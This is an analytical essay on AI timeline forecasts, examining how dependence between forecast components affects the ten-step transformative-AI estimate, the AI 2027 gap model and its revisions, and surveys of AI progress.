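Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of their steps and got 0.4%. They expected critics to accuse them of the multiple-stage fallacy, and replied that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. For example, they put the chance of scaling up chips and power at 46%, and say they would have given a much lower figure without assuming the earlier steps. Other links between steps lower the result, because they think a country close to transformative AI would face a higher risk of war and heavy regulation. Sanders had experience with conditional forecasts, having come fourth in SciCast's contest for them.

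If the ten figures are sound conditional probabilities, the chain rule gives exactly 0.4%, and the estimate does not assume independence. If they are instead marginal probabilities, because the two forecasters adjusted too little for the earlier steps, the one-factor formula gives 2.5% at a ρ of 0.2 and about 8% at 0.5. Perfect dependence gives 16%, the smallest of the ten figures. Most of the judges' range is above even that, so the disagreement must be about the individual figures.

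The first three steps alone multiply to 3.8%, so the forecast could not exceed that even if the other seven were certain. The 16% for running costs lowers the product most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess that transformative AI needs about as much computing as the human brain, with an 80% chance that the true figure is within a factor of 10,000 either way. They think today's hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and will improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years. To meet the cost requirement, the software would therefore have to use about a thousand times less computing than their central guess. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is 17%, very close to their figure. A central guess ten times lower would raise it to 26%, and one a hundred times lower to 37%.

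### Steps that are really obstacles

The most detailed reply to the essay came from a forum critic who argued that several of the steps aren't necessary, because better algorithms can make up for expensive chips and better control software can make up for clumsy robots. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring all five to be above average. This gives one in 32, or 3%, when the correct answer is 50%. Conditional probabilities do not fix this, because the chain rule still gives the chance that every step happens, rather than the chance of the outcome being forecast.

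The same critic thought the computing estimate conflicts with experience. It implies that matching human vision should take millions of times more computing than anyone has used, yet AI systems already match people on many visual tasks. Sanders replied that he could be persuaded to lower the estimate somewhat. He also rejected the comparison with five random numbers because his figures are conditional, but this reply doesn't address the point about necessity.

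Another reader objected that the steps include bad surprises but leave out good ones. War has its own step as a threat, but no step covers the chance, which the reader put at perhaps 20%, that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AI by 2043 more likely. The reader also doubted that the probabilities were fully conditioned on the earlier steps. The essay uses the historical risk of a depression, about 10% in 20 years, but an economy in which AI already does a fifth of all tasks might be much less likely to fall into one.

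Sanders suggested that the main disagreement was about how much AI would speed up AI research, and the critic agreed. Sanders conceded that if the speed-up is large, his figures will look "too low and too independent" to the other side, but he expected a modest one. He wrote that a company that automated half the work of 400 employees would have the output of 800, which he didn't think was path-breaking, and that limited computing power would then hold it back.

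Time is another shared driver. Sanders explained that if capable algorithms arrive only in 2038, four or five years remain for everything else, so one war or shortage is enough to miss 2043. If they arrive in 2028, most delays would not matter. Early success on the first step should therefore raise the probabilities of nearly all the later steps.

Events since 2023 favour the critics on this point, though none of the ten steps is settled. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which is a much larger effect than Sanders expected. World chip sales more than doubled in 2026, so no war, pandemic or depression has cut off the supply yet. There is less evidence about robots, because the recent surprises have been in software and mathematics. Raising the probabilities of the first five steps to 90%, 70%, 50%, 80% and 70%, and leaving the rest unchanged,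 would give 6.7%, which is 17 times the original estimate by the same method. Even if the first five steps were certain, the last five would limit the total to 38%.

### Seven gaps to a superhuman coder

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its dates are based on a model from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that does any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

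The model starts when AI reaches the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take about eight hours. It then adds the months needed to close seven gaps, measured at the pace of progress in 2024. Lifland's estimates were:

| Gap | Median, months | 80% range, months |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 2–144 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 0.5–18 |
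| Work without clear feedback | 6 | 0.8–45 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 0.5–4 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.5–6 |
| Greater speed at lower cost | 6.9 | 1–48 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 1–30 |

Lifland and Jurkovic did not assume independence. Their simulation draws the gaps with a positive correlation, because a world in which one skill is hard to achieve is probably one in which the others are too. To see what that does, treat every gap as lognormal and compare the two extremes:

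| Total of the seven gaps | Gaps independent | Gaps always short or long together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 137 months | 137 months |
| Chance of 6 months or less | under 2% | about 10% |
| Chance of 42 months or less | about 20% | 50% |
| Chance of 25 years or more | about 8% | about 10% |

Correlation makes a very early date much more likely, because an early date requires all seven gaps to be short. It changes the chance of a very late date much less, because one long gap is enough to cause a delay. With seven independent gaps, there is a 52% chance that at least one exceeds the top of its range, so the typical total is long. The model uses an intermediate correlation, and its median date is earlier than independence would have given.

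The gaps are measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace, but closing them takes less calendar time because the simulated AI speeds up research as the gaps close. Lifland's median estimate is that algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder exists. This speed-up is a second shared driver, and it affects every gap still open.

Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028, with an 80% range from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch made their own estimates of the gaps and got a median of 2032. Their median gaps add up to about 75 months, compared with Lifland's 43. After allowing for events outside the model, such as politics, the three forecasts were 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively.

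The title of *AI 2027* is therefore easy to misread. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were later. They wrote the story one period at a time, and one reader pointed out that choosing the most likely next event at every stage produces a timeline that is too early, because delays have long right tails. This effect can be large. If Lifland's seven gaps are lognormal, their most likely lengths are all about a month or less and add up to about five months, while their medians add up to 42 months.

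### A trend that reaches infinity

A pseudonymous critic published a long criticism of the model in 2025. One main objection was to how the model handled time horizons, METR's measure of AI ability based on how long a task takes a person. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40–45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it is 10% quicker than the last, an endless series of doublings takes only 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its starting value. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years, Lifland's requirement in the simpler of his two models, takes 16 doublings, which last 73 months at a steady pace but 37 months at the accelerating one. If AI could handle only 15-second tasks today, the accelerating curve would reach the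 requirement just four months later, and the steady one 27 months later. The forecast therefore depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on AI's starting ability.

The modelers replied that nobody should lower the starting horizon that far and keep the same probability of accelerating growth, because the case for acceleration is stronger at long horizons. They also defended publishing the least bad model they could build, because it lets others check the reasoning. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the write-up. Nearly a year after METR published its horizons, a commenter thought METR's steady exponential had held up and the superexponential had not.

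This weakness is unrelated to correlation between the gaps. Estimating several gaps from the same data is closer to the independence problem. The largest gap comes directly from METR's horizon data, and Lifland and Jurkovic also used that data to size the gaps for large codebases and unclear feedback. An error in the measured horizons would distort several gaps in the same direction.

### Later, then earlier

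The forecasters have revised their dates several times, with different milestones and sometimes different people:

| Published | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland's model) | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland's revised model) | March 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 |
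| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (whole team) | During 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone that also covers research. Its forecast date moved from the end of 2028 to 2027 in three months.

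The May 2025 revision came mostly from allowing for diminishing returns to research. The successor model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo's move back to mid-2028 appeared in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

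METR's report then suggested that the successor model had underestimated this speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

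Critics of this update dispute different steps in the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that the evidence supports faster automation of AI research. But getting from there to expertise in every field may require data from outside AI. METR's report does not bear on that step, so in chain-rule terms it raises the probability of the earlier step but does not change the conditional probability of the later one.

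In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that the speed-up may have a cause other than AI assistants. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around when reasoning models were introduced, and nobody credited that to AI assistants. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company has had one doubling, so Anthropic's may be the same change arriving later. If so, the speed-up would not keep compounding as the forecasts assume.

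### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI 2027 scenario made dated predictions that can be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. Treating each prediction separately, instead of averaging by category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the 65% to about 75% as more data came in. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90% of the prediction.

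The scenario underestimated some developments and overestimated others. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its authors say their biggest overestimate was of public attention to AI. They also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and found no sign that it had. If one general driver had controlled all of these developments, the errors would have been in the same direction.

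The speed-up that AI gives to software research also lagged the forecast, partly because the forecast started too high. According to AI Futures Project, the true speed-up only reached about the level it had estimated for early 2025 in late 2025. An error like this makes growth look slow even if its rate matches the forecast.

The scenario did well in predicting one link, that training an AI to code would also make it a good hacker. FutureSearch (2026) cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers in April 2026. Anthropic's testers reported that these abilities had emerged without specific training.

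The scenario's accuracy depends on the measure used. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with the length of real work tasks that AI completes at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario is more than 110 times too high at both companies, and extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times too high. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. But Naam also finds that the length of tasks AI completes at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies. AI can speed up research at Anthropic even if it completes only short tasks elsewhere, since a company can get a lot of help from AI on many small tasks.

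### When several methods agree

In August 2026 the team used three methods to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. They extrapolated METR's time horizons, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of spring 2028.

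All three methods gave him nearly the same date. He called the methods independent and took their agreement as some reason to be more confident. The forecasters added that they had tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters.

But the methods overlap heavily. One person chose all the parameters, probably with one overall picture of AI progress in mind. Each method sets only the level of ability an automated coder needs, and a single model of computing power and research turns that level into a date. If that model underestimates how fast research speeds up, all three dates are too late by a similar amount.

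In 2023, Jan Magnus and Andrey Vasnev showed that combining economic forecasts as if their errors were unrelated can give a range that is much too narrow. They used this to explain why forecasts by the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan often look too precise. In most of their cases, a believable range needed either correlations estimated from past errors or an assumed correlation above 0.7.

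The formula for the standard deviation of an average forecast is the one for a sum of costs, divided by the number of forecasts. If three methods each have an error with a standard deviation of 12 months, the standard deviation of their average is 6.9 months when the errors are independent and 10.7 months when they correlate at 0.7. With that correlation, adding the second and third methods reduces the error by only about a tenth. Three independent methods, each with a standard deviation of 12 months, would typically give dates spread over about 20 months, so dates much closer together suggest shared inputs, or errors smaller than the forecaster thought.

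In November the team again compared several methods. Simple extrapolations of research skill, labour savings and automation at Anthropic gave dates for the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gave February 2027 when matched to the 1.7-fold speed-up. Most of these estimates rest on data from one company, and several rest on METR's report. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the speed-up, most of the dates would move later together.

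### A survey of 421 forecasters

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress over the coming year. Epoch AI and the organisers analysed the 421 responses. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
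|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

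The benchmark forecasts were close, except for Cybench and, to a lesser extent, OSWorld. Some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests, which may have lowered the Cybench forecast.

Revenue was the largest miss. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

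The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in several areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for AI acting autonomously. All three ratings went up. If the ratings were independent, these medians would imply a 12% chance of that happening. With any dependence between them, the chance could be at most 30%, the lowest of the three medians. More capable models would plausibly push up all three ratings, so the true joint probability was probably above 12%, though a single outcome can't show by how much.

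### Which way the misses lean

Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low. Todd's review of the past 18 months finds that superforecasters, the public and AI experts underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. He had expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it scored 53% a year earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model had a time horizon of five hours when she made the forecast, and by early March a new model had reached about 12, although the measurement is very uncertain. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she graded ten other forecasts early because AI's success in mathematics seemed to have overtaken one of them.

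An older forecast built from factors erred in the same direction. In 2020 Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI by comparing the computing power it might need with trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that her guesses about the requirement have held up well, but that her date now looks too late. A 2023 version that let AI speed up research moved the median from 2053 to 2043, which the article also considers late. If the requirement was about right, the error probably came from the trends. The trends multiply, so moderate errors in the same direction compound. If spending, chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency are each 1.5 times the forecast after a year, affordable computing power is 3.4 times the forecast.

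Forecasts of AI's effects on society have tended to be too high or about right. The survey's respondents expected more public concern than there was, while Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment so far.

### How much of this comes from assuming independence?

Little of the measured error can come from treating linked components as independent. Survey respondents gave one number per question, so their errors on benchmarks and revenue did not come from combining components. Even for the combined revenue of three companies, they forecast the total directly. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours and Todd's forecasts of benchmark scores were wrong because each forecaster extrapolated too slow a trend.

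The gaps model included positive correlation from the start. Without it, Lifland and Jurkovic's median would have been later and, on the evidence of November 2026, probably worse. Their main revisions concerned how strongly AI speeds up research, which affects the central forecast. A forecast that treats that speed-up as fixed, or underestimates it, leaves out a shared driver, and increasing the correlation between the gaps would not correct this.

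The ten-step estimate is the only case where dependence could matter much, and nobody can judge its accuracy before 2043. If its figures are really marginal probabilities presented as conditional ones, ignoring dependence could have lowered the estimate by a factor of up to 40, from 16% to 0.4%. Any further error would have to come from the ten figures themselves or from steps that turn out to be unnecessary.

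Surveys could measure the effect directly by asking the same people how likely each of several benchmarks is to pass a threshold and how likely it is that all of them will. None of the surveys described here asked both questions, so the record shows that many forecasts missed in the same direction but not whether the forecasters had allowed for that possibility.
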